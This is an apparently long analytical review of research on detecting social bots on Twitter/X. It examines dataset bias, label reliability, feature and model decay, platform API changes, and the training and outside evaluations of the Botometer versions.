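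The finding that supervised detectors generalise badly isn't new. Echeverría and colleagues' LOBO study, among others, had already shown it. Cresci and colleagues accuse Hays and colleagues of pretending that the field thought the problem solved. As evidence, they quote the phrase "accurate, reliable and fit for use", but in the paper that phrase describes what high scores suggest about bot detection, and the next sentence rejects the idea. Hays and colleagues also write that researchers in the field don't consider the problem solved, and they cite LOBO.

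Two smaller complaints from Cresci and colleagues are better justified. Hays and colleagues had first named the wrong study as the source of the earthquake accounts, which they corrected. They also cite Cresci's 2020 review as support for the view that existing methods can adapt, although the review is largely a critique of those methods. Earlier work had measured the failure, but Hays and colleagues were the first to trace it to particular decisions about which accounts to collect and how to label them.

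An unbiased dataset would need a random sample of all bots, which nobody can draw because operators hide their bots. Nobody knows how many botnets exist or how many bots each has. Bots in one botnet also share an operator and a purpose, so they will always have peculiarities that set them apart from other bots. Cresci and colleagues conclude that bias in the datasets comes mostly from the nature of bots and isn't the dataset creators' fault.

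This is the most important of the five objections, and it is right about the bots, because no amount of care would have produced a complete sample of them. Hays and colleagues offer no way to get one. They expect little from more datasets collected in the same way, and they ask platforms to share what they know.

The worst examples come from the human accounts, so bots' attempts to hide don't explain them. The word "earthquake" distinguished the human accounts in cresci-2017, and the verified badge distinguished those in twibot-2020. It is hard to confirm that an account belongs to a person, but researchers can at least avoid choosing all their human accounts by one topic or automatically labeling famous accounts as human.

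Cresci and colleagues also object that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised classifiers yet drew conclusions about all detectors. The title and abstract of the Hays paper do refer to bot detection in general, and its experiments don't cover detectors that compare accounts with each other.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that the datasets are biased and that supervised detectors do badly on unfamiliar bots. Both want researchers to publish how they collected and labelled accounts. The revised reply includes a checklist that covers this, as well as testing detectors on different kinds of bot and checking a sample of the results by hand. They disagree about whether better data could solve the problem or only reduce it.

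### How reliable the labels are

Hays and colleagues treated every label as correct because nobody had better ones. If some labels are wrong, a classifier learns the labellers' mistakes along with the quirks in how the accounts were collected.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, question the labels used to train Botometer. The largest group of accounts labelled as bots is the honeypot accounts, which Lee and colleagues had called "content polluters" without claiming that they were automated. Other accounts were labelled as bots for joining "follow trains", in which political activists follow one another to gain followers quickly. A classifier trained on such labels would learn to recognise spammy or pushy accounts, whether or not software ran them.

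They also inspected accounts that Botometer had flagged. In the first check, they scored the followers of seven German political parties in May 2019, using a high cut-off from an earlier study. They sorted the 270,572 flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, 109 in all. They examined these accounts' tweets, timing, conversations and the programs that had sent the tweets, and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once. For the second check, they obtained a list of 197,971 flagged accounts from a study of vaccine tweets. Of the 121 they could examine, 116 showed no sign of automation. The other five were partly or wholly automated but harmless, such as a Dutch feed of research jobs.

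Even with no bots among the 109 accounts, up to about 3% of all the flagged followers could be bots. The larger uncertainty is whether Gallwitz and Kreil would have recognised a convincing bot. Crowd workers missed three quarters of the social spambots in 2017, and Gallwitz and Kreil had already argued in public that social bots were largely a myth. Cresci and colleagues also object that Gallwitz and Kreil published no labelling rules and counted some accounts that post automatically, such as those of news agencies, as human. If the definition of a bot included any partial automation, a few of the 230 accounts would be relabelled as bots. But the woman Gallwitz and Kreil describe who once asked Microsoft for help with her account would not be a bot under any definition.

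These checks test a detector's output, not the benchmark labels, so they can't show how many labels are wrong. Agreement between annotators is the usual substitute, but it can make labels look more or less accurate than they are. Varol and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with the classifier on 79% of accounts, slightly more often than with one another. They took this as a sign of high confidence in both, but the annotators and the classifier could have relied on the same wrong signs of a bot.

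In *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017), all four annotators agreed on 81% to 96% of accounts, depending on how popular the accounts were. BotOrNot? gave the same label as the annotators for only 43% to 59% of accounts. The annotators, BotOrNot? or both were often wrong, and the agreement figures don't show which.

Annotators can also agree closely because their rule is easy to apply. In *Towards Automatic Bot Detection in Twitter for Health-related Tasks* (2019), two professional annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, which is close to perfect. They labelled an account as a bot if it didn't seem to post personal information. This rule would label a pharmacy's account as a bot even if the owner typed every tweet.

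Political opinions affect these judgements too. Hays and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 in which people tended to think that accounts with opposing views were bots. *Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) also found that partisan leanings explained systematic errors in judging who was a bot. The participants in these experiments did not label the benchmarks, so the size of the effect on the datasets is unknown. This bias matters most for datasets built around elections, where a classifier could learn to treat one side's vocabulary as a sign of automation.

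Later teams have tried to get better labels. *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* (2019) argues that only experts should label bots. Feng and colleagues added further steps because their crowd's labeling was "not reliable on its own". *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) used a program that labels accounts about as accurately as a crowd would, but warns that the program may miss bots. Any bots it misses are labeled human, so a detector trained on the data will learn to classify similar accounts as human.

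Experts labelled 1,000 of TwiBot-22's million accounts, and a combination of rules and classifiers labelled the rest. This combination matched the experts on 90.5% of the 200 accounts held back for testing. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* reports that TwiBot-22's labels are 10.5% more accurate than TwiBot-20's. The figure seems to come from subtracting 80% from 90.5%, but 80% was the pass mark for TwiBot-20's annotators on test questions, not a measurement of its labels. Experts who judged accounts from both datasets agreed more often with TwiBot-22's labels, which is better evidence of improvement.

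Even so, 86% of accounts in TwiBot-22 are labelled human. If the experts found bots at a similar rate, labelling every account human would have matched their judgments about 86% of the time, which is not far below 90.5%. An error rate of 9.5% across a million accounts would mean about 95,000 wrong labels, in a dataset with 140,000 accounts labelled as bots.

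## Do the features stop working, or only the models trained on them?

Poor samples and wrong labels limit a detector from the start, but one trained on good data can still lose accuracy as accounts change. Retraining repairs model decay, where the features still separate bots from humans but the learned rule is out of date, but not feature decay, where the features themselves have become less informative. Both can contribute to the same drop in accuracy, even in a detector with a single feature.

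Suppose a detector uses one feature, the share of an account's posts that contain links. The share averages 20% among people and 80% among bots, and in both groups it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best cut-off is halfway, at 50%. That is three standard deviations from either average, so the detector catches 99.9% of bots and wrongly flags 0.1% of people.

Now the bots' average drops to 40%. The old cut-off is one standard deviation above that average, so the detector catches only 16% of bots. Retraining moves the cut-off to 30%, which catches 84% of bots but also flags 16% of people. If the bots' average drops to 20%, the two curves coincide, and any cut-off flags equal shares of people and bots.

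| Bots' average | Cut-off | Bots caught | People flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| 40% | 50% (old) | 16% | 0.1% | 0.58 |
| 40% | 30% (retrained) | 84% | 16% | 0.84 |
| 20% | any | same as people | same as bots | 0.5 |

When the bots' average falls to 40%, the old detector loses 0.42 of balanced accuracy. Retraining recovers 0.26 of that loss, which is the part due to model decay. The remaining 0.16 is due to feature decay. The retrained detector is also much less useful than its balanced accuracy of 0.84 suggests. If 5% of a platform's accounts are bots, 97% of the accounts the original detector flagged were bots, compared with 22% of those the retrained detector flags.

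Splitting a real loss this way requires the old detector's score on old accounts, its score on new accounts, and a retrained detector's score on the new accounts. Varol and colleagues reported all three (0.95, 0.85 and 0.89), but few others have.

### Four reasons why the gap changes

In the example, the bots changed. The gap between bots and people can also change if the mix of bots, the people, or the platform changes.

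Most researchers blame bot operators for the features' decline, as Cresci does in his history of three waves of bots. *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet* (2017) similarly says that the known features were "fading" because botmasters must have followed the research. This is a guess about what botmasters read, and the paper also gives a rival explanation. Public datasets mixed many types of bot, so researchers looked for features common to all of them, and the Bursty and Star Wars bots lacked those features.

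There is better evidence of adaptation from Turkey, where operators use bots to manipulate Twitter's list of trending topics. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) found that 84% of the attacking accounts created in 2020 first took part in an attack in 2021 or later, with peaks around Twitter's purges of February 2021, November 2021 and June 2022. Operators apparently keep spare accounts, or buy them from someone who does, and switch to them when Twitter removes the ones in use. Among the accounts that Twitter had not suspended, 65% began attacking more than a year after they were created, possibly because Twitter filtered new accounts more strictly. These operators were responding to Twitter's enforcement, not to a published classifier, but a detector that relied on account age would still get worse, even if the bots' posts didn't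 change.

A detector can lose accuracy because the mix of bots changes, even if no bot changes its behavior. Suppose 90% of bots are the link spammers of the example and 10% only retweet, and that the retweeters share links as rarely as people do. The detector catches only the link spammers, which are 90% of all bots. If retweeting becomes more profitable and the split becomes half and half, it catches 50%. Retraining on the share of links can't help, because the retweeters never differed from people on it. The detector needs another feature, even though no operator has disguised anything. Echeverría and colleagues trained a classifier without one botnet, and it missed nearly all of that botnet, which shows how large this effect can be.

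People can change too. If their average share of posts with links rises to 40% while the bots stay at 80%, the old cut-off still catches nearly every bot but flags 16% of people instead of 0.1%. Retraining moves the cut-off to 60%, which catches 98% of bots and flags 2% of people. If a detector starts flagging more people but catches as many bots as before, the people have probably changed, or the sample of them is different. Yang and colleagues' detector caught fewer bots and flagged more people when Cresci and colleagues tested it.

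Luceri, Deb and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of bot and human behavior during elections*, compared how bots and people behaved in 2016 and 2018. According to Defense One's *Twitter Bots Are Becoming More Human-Like* (2019), they took 244,699 accounts that had tweeted about politics in both years, and Botometer classed 12.6% of them, about 31,000, as bots. In 2016 these accounts mostly retweeted, in a mechanical rhythm. By 2018 their activity was closer to that of the people in the sample. Because the study followed the same accounts, a change in the mix of accounts can't explain the shift, as it could in most studies. The main weakness is that the labels came from Botometer. Any bot that had become convincing enough to fool it would count as a person, and any person it wrongly flagged would make the "bots" look more human.

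### What the platform changed

A platform can alter a feature for every account at once. X's *Changelog* (2025), which covers the company's API, lists several such changes with their dates.

Each tweet used to include the name of the program that sent it. iClarified's *Twitter to Stop Showing Which Device Tweets Originate From* (2022) reported on 14 November 2022 that Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, had announced the end of the public label. On 20 December 2022 the company also removed the field from the data it supplies to developers, and the log lists no restoration up to January 2025. Yang and colleagues had built a feature on this field, and Gallwitz and Kreil used the field when they checked accounts for automation by hand. Retraining can't bring back a feature whose values nobody outside the company can see. A detector trained with the field can't score a new account unless someone guesses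 the missing value.

The meaning of the verified badge has changed. Twitter used to give the badge to accounts it had certified as authentic, and Feng and colleagues relied on this when they labelled every verified account in TwiBot-20 as human. On 21 December 2022 the company added a field that records the type of verification as blue, business, government or none. X sells the blue type. UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from Poland's communications regulator, reports that on 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included selling a badge that did not confirm the account holder's identity. A detector trained on TwiBot-20 to classify every verified account as human would now misclassify any bot whose operator had bought a badge. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the platform's decision made the badge a less robust feature.

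Varol and colleagues used statistics on the length of tweets, which Twitter limited to 140 characters at the time and to 280 from November 2017. Since 31 May 2023 developers have been able to retrieve longer posts, so those statistics can now take values that were absent from older detectors' training data. Developers could not create long posts through the current interface until 9 August 2024. For at least 14 months, a long post had therefore probably not been sent through that interface, but after that its length no longer indicated this. On 26 June 2023 X also removed follower lists from its Basic and Pro paid access tiers as part of a wider restriction of access to its data, so users of those tiers could no longer compute many network features.

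### Have the features of bots drifted?

Alzahrani, Beale and Hendley (2025), in *Bots Don’t Sit Still*, tested whether bots change over time. They took 2,615 promotional bots, which advertise things such as products and jobs, from published datasets and scraped 2.8 million of their tweets. For each year from 2009 to 2020, they added up ten quantities across all the bots, including original tweets, retweets, replies, tweets with links, tweets with hashtags, tweets with emojis and tweets that repeated earlier text. Nine of the quantities rose, and the tenth, the number of languages, fell slightly. They conclude that none of the ten is stationary, meaning that none fluctuates around a constant level, and that bots adapt.

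The statistics don't support so firm a conclusion. Alzahrani and colleagues ran two tests with opposite starting assumptions. The augmented Dickey–Fuller test, which assumes that a series is not stationary, did not reject that assumption for any of the ten series. The KPSS test, which assumes that a series is stationary, rejected that assumption at the usual 5% level only for retweets and emojis. For the other eight series, neither test rejected its starting assumption, which is unsurprising with twelve data points each.

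A bigger problem is that the yearly totals could rise even if no bot changed its behaviour. Alzahrani and colleagues collected at most the 3,200 most recent tweets of each account. A bot that posted 1,000 tweets every year from 2009 to 2020 would therefore appear to have posted nothing before 2017, 200 tweets in 2017, and 1,000 in each later year. Alzahrani and colleagues acknowledge that the limit under-represents the early behaviour of the oldest bots and say that it may weaken the trends in the early years. It seems more likely to have created or exaggerated upward trends.

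The totals also depend heavily on the Amazon bots from the 2017 study by Cresci and colleagues, which make up 151 of the 2,615 accounts but 39% of the tweets (1.08 million). That is about 7,200 tweets per account, more than double the stated limit, so either the limit didn't apply to these accounts or one of the figures is wrong.

Most detectors use rates and shares rather than totals, and a share, such as the share of posts with links, can stay constant while both the posts and the links multiply. A second analysis is closer to what a detector measures. It sorts the bots into three generations by the year they first appear in the data: 2009–2012, 2013–2016 and 2017–2020. In all three generations, most posts contained repeated text, and neutral posts were the most common, followed by positive and then negative ones. But bots rarely replied in the first generation and replied more in the later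 two, and each generation used more images than the one before. The 3,200-tweet limit affects this analysis too, because the first tweet collected from a busy old bot may date from years after it started, which would put the bot in too late a generation.

Alzahrani and colleagues then described each tweet by 18 yes-or-no features, such as whether it had a link or several hashtags, and measured the correlation between every pair of features. Of the 153 pairs, 52 had a moderate or strong correlation in the first generation, 92 in the second and 128 in the third. The correlation between multiple hashtags and images, for example, kept growing. A random forest learns such combinations, so one trained on older bots could misclassify newer ones. But stronger correlations are also more regular patterns, which a retrained detector might pick up more easily.

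The scraping could reach only accounts that still existed around 2021. This study includes 205 of the 22,223 bots from Lee and colleagues' honeypots. Some of the others may have been left out because they weren't promotional, but Twitter had removed many bots by then, and those may have behaved differently from the ones that remained. Alzahrani and colleagues discuss this risk.

The study includes no human accounts and tests no detector. Ordinary users probably also posted more images and emojis in 2020 than in 2009. If so, the bots may only have followed the same trend, and the gap between bots and people may be as wide as ever. The changes also don't look much like attempts to hide. The second generation posted more than the first and put links in 56.8% of its posts, as one would expect from advertisers who wanted more customers. Alzahrani and colleagues call bots "dynamic adversaries",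 but they found drift in a sample of surviving bots. They concede that separating the platform's influence from adaptation by bots remains an open challenge.

### Do old features still detect newer bots?

Retraining a detector on old features and testing it on newer bots is a more direct test of feature decay. De Nicola, Petrocchi and Pratelli did this in *On the efficacy of old features for the detection of new bots* (2025, first published in 2021), using features that Cresci and colleagues had used in 2015 to detect fake followers. One set came from the profile, such as the number of followers and whether the account had a biography. The other set was the four shares of an account's recent tweets that contained hashtags, contained links, contained mentions or were retweets. For comparison, they also tried Botometer's score and the share of tweets sent through unofficial programs.

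They combined six datasets from 2018 and 2019 into five tests and trained five algorithms on each. The table gives the random forests' balanced accuracy under ten-fold cross-validation.

| Bots and people | Profile features | Tweet rates | Botometer's score | Unofficial programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots, celebrities | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Self-declared bots, verified accounts | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
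| Fake followers, verified accounts | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Bots and people tweeting about stocks | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Bots and people retweeting in Italian | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The last row is the most informative. Botometer combined over 1,000 features, but its classifier was fixed in advance, and it did little better than guessing on the retweeting bots, even though De Nicola and colleagues let the algorithm choose a new cut-off for its score. A model using four simple rates, fitted to the same accounts, reached 0.82. The old features still contained the information needed to find most of these bots, but the old model failed to use it. On the stock bots, the fixed model did almost as well as the refitted features, so retraining gained little.

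The unofficial-programs feature gave good results only on bots that did not hide that they were bots. On fake followers it was no better than chance, because they did not tweet through such programs. In these tests, the feature had already stopped being useful against any bot that posed as a person by the time X removed the field in 2022.

The study makes old features look better than they probably are. De Nicola and colleagues tested each classifier on accounts from the same dataset it had trained on, a practice that Hays and colleagues criticised. The near-perfect scores come from separating openly declared bots from celebrities and verified users, who have many followers, a task that would have been easy in any year. The bots with suspicious retweeting patterns had been selected for their retweeting, so their retweet rate was likely to identify them.

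The result for fake followers also depends on excluding accounts with few tweets. De Nicola and colleagues kept only accounts with at least 400 tweets, which reduced the number of fake followers from 699 to 217. With minimums of 100 to 300 tweets, the AUC of the tweet rates was about 0.73 to 0.75, compared with over 0.9 at 400.

The bots' age is also unclear. The paper lists 2019 as the average creation year of the accounts in the Italian set, but these accounts all retweeted something between 17 and 30 June 2018, so they must have existed by then. The column probably gives the year of the dataset, and the bots may be several years older.

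Fake followers do provide some evidence that the features themselves become less useful. In 2015 these easily obtained features classified more than 95% of accounts correctly. On the later fake followers, the best random forest caught 73%, and 85% when De Nicola and colleagues removed enough verified accounts to make the bots 40% of the data. They infer that even this simple kind of bot had evolved. That may be right, but the human accounts used for comparison also changed, from volunteers and Italian voters to verified accounts, which may explain some of the drop.

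### How fast does accuracy fall?

To measure a rate of decay, researchers would need samples of the same kinds of bot and the same kinds of people, collected in the same way at regular intervals. Nobody in this literature seems to have such samples. The two studies that give a time frame for the loss both changed the kind of account along with the date.

da Mata, Dias and Salles, in *Detecção de Bots Sociais*, arranged published datasets by date into six periods from 2010 to 2021, each with 2,000 bots and 2,000 people. They kept ten profile features that every dataset contained, partly because Twitter had stopped supplying some others over the years. They then trained three standard kinds of model on each of the first five periods (a nearest-neighbour classifier, a support vector machine and a small neural network) and tested each model on every later period. A model's useful life ended when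 its accuracy fell below 75%. They conclude that no model lasted more than four years.

| Period | Where the bots came from |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Honeypots |
| 2012 | Fake followers bought in 2013 |
| 2014 | Fake followers bought in 2013 |
| 2016 | The politician's, Talnts, Amazon and job-offer bots |
| 2018 | Bots labelled around the US midterm elections |
| 2021 | Accounts from all earlier sets that still existed |

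The bots for 2012 and 2014 are the same 3,351 purchased accounts, which appear in two of the published datasets. A model trained on "2012" and tested on "2014" was therefore tested on bots from its own training data, which helps explain why its accuracy held up. Most models lost accuracy in 2016, when the bots in the data switched from fake followers to social spambots and job-offer bots. Several models then recovered in 2018. The neural network trained on 2014, for example, did worst on 2016 and better on 2018, though it stayed below the 75% line. If bots had become steadily less like earlier ones, an old model would not have improved on the later data.

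The neural network trained on the 2016 bots, the most varied group, also exceeded the four-year limit, staying above 75% until the last test in 2021. The variety of the training data seems to have mattered more than its age.

New neural networks trained on each period with the same ten features did well on held-back accounts from that period. The features could still separate each set of bots from its people, so most of the accuracy the older models lost was due to model decay. As with other tests within one dataset, these results may not carry over to other accounts.

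The models lost accuracy mainly on bots. For each kind of model, da Mata and colleagues report the harmonic mean, across tests, of the share of bots it caught. These means range from 0.04 to 0.17, while the corresponding figures for people range from 0.83 to 0.88. A single result near zero can pull a harmonic mean close to zero, so the low figures don't show what share of bots the models typically caught. But each kind of model must have missed most of the bots in at least one test, and none did nearly so badly on people.

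The fastest recorded loss took seven months. In *Emotional Bots*, Andriotis and Takasu trained a classifier on spammers from Yang and colleagues, accounts from Cresci and colleagues' 2017 study, and accounts hand-labelled by Varol and colleagues. Its features included profile counts and the emotional tone and topics of tweets. It scored 0.95 on held-out accounts. Seven months later, without retraining, it scored 0.67 on 4,567 accounts. The paper reports separate scores of 0.89 for people and 0.30 for bots.

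These last two figures appear to be specificity and recall, since their average, weighted by the proportions of people and bots, is 0.67. Balanced accuracy was therefore about 0.60. Labelling every account human would have been right for about 63% of them.

The seven months probably had little to do with the loss of accuracy. The new accounts came from a dataset that another team published in 2017, around the time Andriotis and Takasu trained their classifier, so the bots in it were no newer than the classifier. But they were a different kind of bot. The accounts in the dataset were chosen by popularity, and some had millions of followers. Andriotis and Takasu attribute the loss to this difference in structure.

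The rest of the test set was Varol and colleagues' accounts, collected again. The classifier correctly recognised 84% of the people among them, although it had trained on many of them. It had recognised 97% of held-out people from all the training datasets together. The accounts in this group may have changed in seven months, or the group may have been harder to classify from the start. Andriotis and Takasu give no earlier score for this group alone.

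## Can retraining keep a general-purpose detector accurate?

In several of these tests, a newly trained model did well on accounts that an older one classified poorly, which suggests that regular retraining could keep a detector accurate. Botometer's developers retrained it regularly between 2014 and 2020 and published most of the details.

### Four versions of Botometer

Botometer, originally called BotOrNot?, opened to the public in May 2014. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) reports that the service handled over a million requests in its first two years. By 2018 it was handling more than 250,000 a day. The table draws on *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* and *Botometer V4* (2020), Indiana University's announcement of the fourth version.

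| Version | In use | Features | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 to May 2016 | 1,150 | Honeypot bots and people from Lee and colleagues |
| 2 | May 2016 to May 2018 | 1,150 | The same, plus Varol and colleagues' hand-labelled accounts |
| 3 | May 2018 to September 2020 | 1,209, later 1,160 | The same, plus cresci-2017, porn bots, bought fake followers, celebrities and accounts reported by users |
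| 4 | From September 2020 | Over 1,000 | Honeypot accounts dropped; bots that tweet about stocks, political bots, self-declared bots and several hand-labelled sets added |

Version 2 was developed after AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85 on newer accounts. Its new training data left out some of the hardest cases, because Varol and colleagues discarded every account their volunteers marked "undecided". The final dataset contained 2,573 of the 3,000 accounts.

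For version 3, the developers added features aimed at political influence campaigns. One feature compares an account's time zone with that of its followers, because an account that claims to be in New York while most of its followers are in Moscow is suspicious. Another looks for mass deletion. If an account has averaged one tweet a day over five years, based on its current total, but has posted 500 a day for the last two days, it has probably been deleting tweets. Twitter then stopped supplying the time zone and language fields, and the developers had to remove 49 features.

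Retraining improved accuracy on the kinds of bot that the developers added. When they trained models on larger and larger collections, accuracy on the older datasets stayed high. The biggest gain came from adding porn bots, which have realistic profiles and very few tweets.

### What outside tests found

Gilani, Kochmar and Crowcroft, in *Classification of Twitter Accounts into Automated Agents and Human Users*, compared BotOrNot? with four human annotators on about 3,500 accounts active in April 2016. They counted a score of 50% or more as "bot". BotOrNot? agreed with the annotators 48% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 89% of the time. Calling every account human would have matched the annotators' final labels 57% of the time.

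The gap between the 95% claimed for Botometer in 2016 and the 48% doesn't measure change over time, because the 95% is an AUC measured on honeypot accounts and the 48% is a rate of agreement on different accounts. *A Network Topology Approach to Bot Classification* (Cornelissen, Barnett and colleagues, 2018) treats the 48% as Botometer's accuracy and infers from the gap that the tool deteriorated quickly.

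The two tests also used different definitions of a bot. Gilani and colleagues counted any account that regularly used automation, including those of CNN and the BBC. BotOrNot? was trained on spammy accounts that followed honeypots, so a low score for CNN was correct under its definition.

The definition doesn't explain all the disagreement. *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* reports 44% agreement between BotOrNot? and the annotators for accounts with about 1,000 followers. The annotators labelled 39% of these accounts as bots, so even if BotOrNot? missed every one of them, it must also have flagged at least 28% of the accounts labelled human.

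Echeverría and colleagues tested Botometer on the botnets from their LOBO study. They used up to 1,000 accounts from each class and counted scores above 0.5 as "bot". The last column of the table shows whether version 3's training data included the class.

| Class of bots | Flagged | In version 3's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Talnts bots | 99% | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues' spammers | 98% | Yes |
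| Job-offer bots, quieter group | 98% | Yes |
| Fake followers from all three shops | 97% | Yes |
| Amazon bots | 94% | Yes |
| Politician's bots | 92% | Yes |
| Attackers of a journalist, smaller group | 83% | No |
| Job-offer bots, busier group | 66% | Yes |
| Attackers of a journalist, larger group | 59% | No |
| Honeypot bots from a 2015 research contest | 28% | No |
| Hand-labelled bots with about 1,000 followers | 21% | No |
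| Hand-labelled bots with about 100,000 followers | 11% | No |
| Accounts flagged by DeBot | 8% | No |
| Bursty bots | 2.75% | No |

Echeverría and colleagues don't say which version they tested, but judging by the scores, it was probably version 3, which came out on 11 May 2018, a few months before their study. When Cresci and colleagues tested an earlier version, it caught only 21% of the politician's bots. Version 2 added some 2,500 hand-labelled accounts to the training data, which seems unlikely to have raised this to 92%, but version 3 was trained on those very bots. If they tested version 3, the high scores for social spambots show only that it recognised accounts it had trained on.

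The low scores have several causes. Bursty bots were almost inactive, and *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a guide by Botometer's developers, acknowledges that the tool struggles with inactive accounts. DeBot detects synchronised tweeting, which isn't visible in a single account's features, and some of the accounts it flags may belong to people. The hand-labelled bots are the ones Gilani and colleagues used, so some of the accounts belong to well-known organisations that schedule their tweets.

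Gallwitz and Kreil report that Botometer both mistook people for bots and failed to detect real bots. In April 2018, version 2 flagged 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots at the usual 50% cut-off. In May 2019, version 3 missed 60.7% of the openly automated accounts collected by Botwiki, an online archive of bots. The developers then added Botwiki's bots to the training data for version 4.

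Botometer's developers answered a similar criticism by saying that politicians' staff often use scheduling tools, so some of these accounts are automated. That may explain some of the flags, but a senator's account with scheduled posts is not a social bot, and a reader who saw it flagged would wrongly conclude that it was.

### Choosing the training data

If Botometer's errors come from its training data, the obvious remedy is more data. Kai-Cheng Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, found that less can be better. (This is one of Botometer's developers, not the Yang who studied spammers in 2011.)

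The researchers built a smaller detector, later released as BotometerLite, whose 20 features all come from the account's profile, because Twitter let outsiders look up 8.6 million profiles a day but the tweets of only 43,200 accounts. One feature measures how likely the letter pairs in a username are, based on two million real usernames, because some bots have random strings as usernames. The researchers left out account age because it depends on when the data was collected and including it made the detector less accurate.

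When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, the AUC sometimes fell below 0.5, so some datasets contradicted one another. More training data helps if the labels are right and all the accounts come from the same population, and neither condition held here. So they treated the choice of datasets as something to optimise:

1. Take the eight datasets on which version 3 of Botometer had been trained. They can be combined in 247 ways that include both bots and people.
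2. Train a random forest of 100 trees on each combination.
3. Measure each forest's AUC on four datasets outside the eight, and its AUC in five-fold cross-validation.
4. Measure how closely its scores follow Botometer's on 100,000 random accounts without labels.
5. Rank the 247 forests on each of these six tests, multiply each forest's six ranks together, and keep the forest with the lowest product.

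The winning model was trained on five of the eight datasets. It left out the honeypot accounts, the porn bots and one set of bought fake followers, which together made up 73% of the accounts. The table compares its AUC with those of Botometer and a random forest trained on all eight datasets.

| Tested on | Botometer | All eight datasets | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots, verified accounts | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
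| midterm-2018 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Cross-validation | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Adding datasets did no harm to Botometer, which seems to contradict this, but that finding concerned accuracy on datasets already in the training data and used 1,209 features. With 20 features, contradictory datasets are harder to reconcile, and accuracy falls on unfamiliar accounts.

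The gains are large only on the first two test sets, which are easy. Hays and colleagues could classify midterm-2018 with a single question. On the two hand-labelled sets the improvement over using all the data is 0.03 or 0.04, and the result on rtbust-2019 is well below Botometer's.

The researchers also used the four outside datasets to pick the best of 247 forests, so those datasets weren't really unseen, even though no forest trained on them. The best of many candidates usually scores higher on the tests used to select it than it will elsewhere, and the researchers had no fifth dataset to check for this. Ranking by agreement with Botometer adds another bias, since a forest can rank higher by repeating Botometer's mistakes.

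Forests trained and tested within a single dataset reached 0.84 on gilani-2017 and 0.87 on rtbust-2019, the two hard datasets. The same 20 features could therefore separate bots from people fairly well in these datasets once the forest had labels from the same source. Choosing among old datasets recovered very little of that performance.

Even a model that ranks unfamiliar accounts well needs a cut-off score to separate bots from humans. The best cut-off fell from 0.48 in cross-validation to 0.32 on the outside datasets because new bots got lower scores than familiar ones. Finding the right cut-off for a new set of accounts therefore requires labelling some of them.

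### One classifier for each kind of bot

Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues describe the design of Botometer version 4 in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020). They noticed that when a random forest trained on one dataset scored accounts from another, human accounts mostly still got low scores, but bots no longer got high ones. The most useful feature also depended on the type of bot. For fake followers it was the ratio of accounts followed to followers, and for traditional spambots it was how much their use of adjectives varied.

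A single forest has to find rules that work for all these bots at once. The new design splits up the job:

1. Sort the bots in the training data into types, such as spammers, fake followers, self-declared bots and political bots, with a class for the rest.
2. Train one general forest on all the bots and all the people. This is the old Botometer.
3. For each type, train a specialist forest on the bots of that type and an equal number of people drawn from all the datasets.
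4. Give a new account to every forest. Each specialist's vote is its bot score. The general forest's vote is one minus its bot score, so it votes strongly when it thinks the account is a person.
5. Take the strongest vote, and report the bot score of the forest that cast it.

Suppose the general forest gives an account a bot score of 0.3, which counts as a 0.7 vote that the account is human. If the fake-follower specialist gives it 0.85 and the other specialists give it less, the final score is 0.85, because 0.85 is higher than 0.7. The old Botometer would have reported 0.3. If the fake-follower specialist had given 0.6, the final score would also have been 0.3, because 0.6 is lower than 0.7.

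A bot needs to resemble only one known type to get a high score. But this design depends on the types being real groups, which Hays and colleagues dispute.

To test it, Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues held six datasets out of training. They also merged the datasets into one test set without duplicates.

| Test | Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six datasets | Version 3 | 42% | 52% | 47% |
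| Average of six datasets | Specialists | 84% | 64% | 73% |
| Merged test set | Version 3 | 77% | 70% | 73% |
| Merged test set | Specialists | 86% | 70% | 77% |

The 56% improvement in F1 reported in the paper's abstract is an average over six datasets. Three of these came from critics of Botometer and overlap. One has only 27 bots, and the other two contain self-declared bots that were also in the training data, although the specialists still did well after the researchers removed those bots (F1 of 0.84 and 0.80). On the merged set, which counts each account once, F1 rose by only 5%. That set isn't balanced, since three quarters of its bots are from stock-2018.

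The merged set has 9,432 bots and 8,862 people. With a recall of 86% and a precision of 70%, the specialists must have wrongly flagged about 3,500 people, or 39%. Version 3's figures imply that it wrongly flagged 35%. If 5% of a platform's accounts were bots and the detector performed as it did here, only about one flagged account in ten would be a bot. Taking the strongest vote finds more bots partly because it gives every account, including those run by people, several chances to be flagged.

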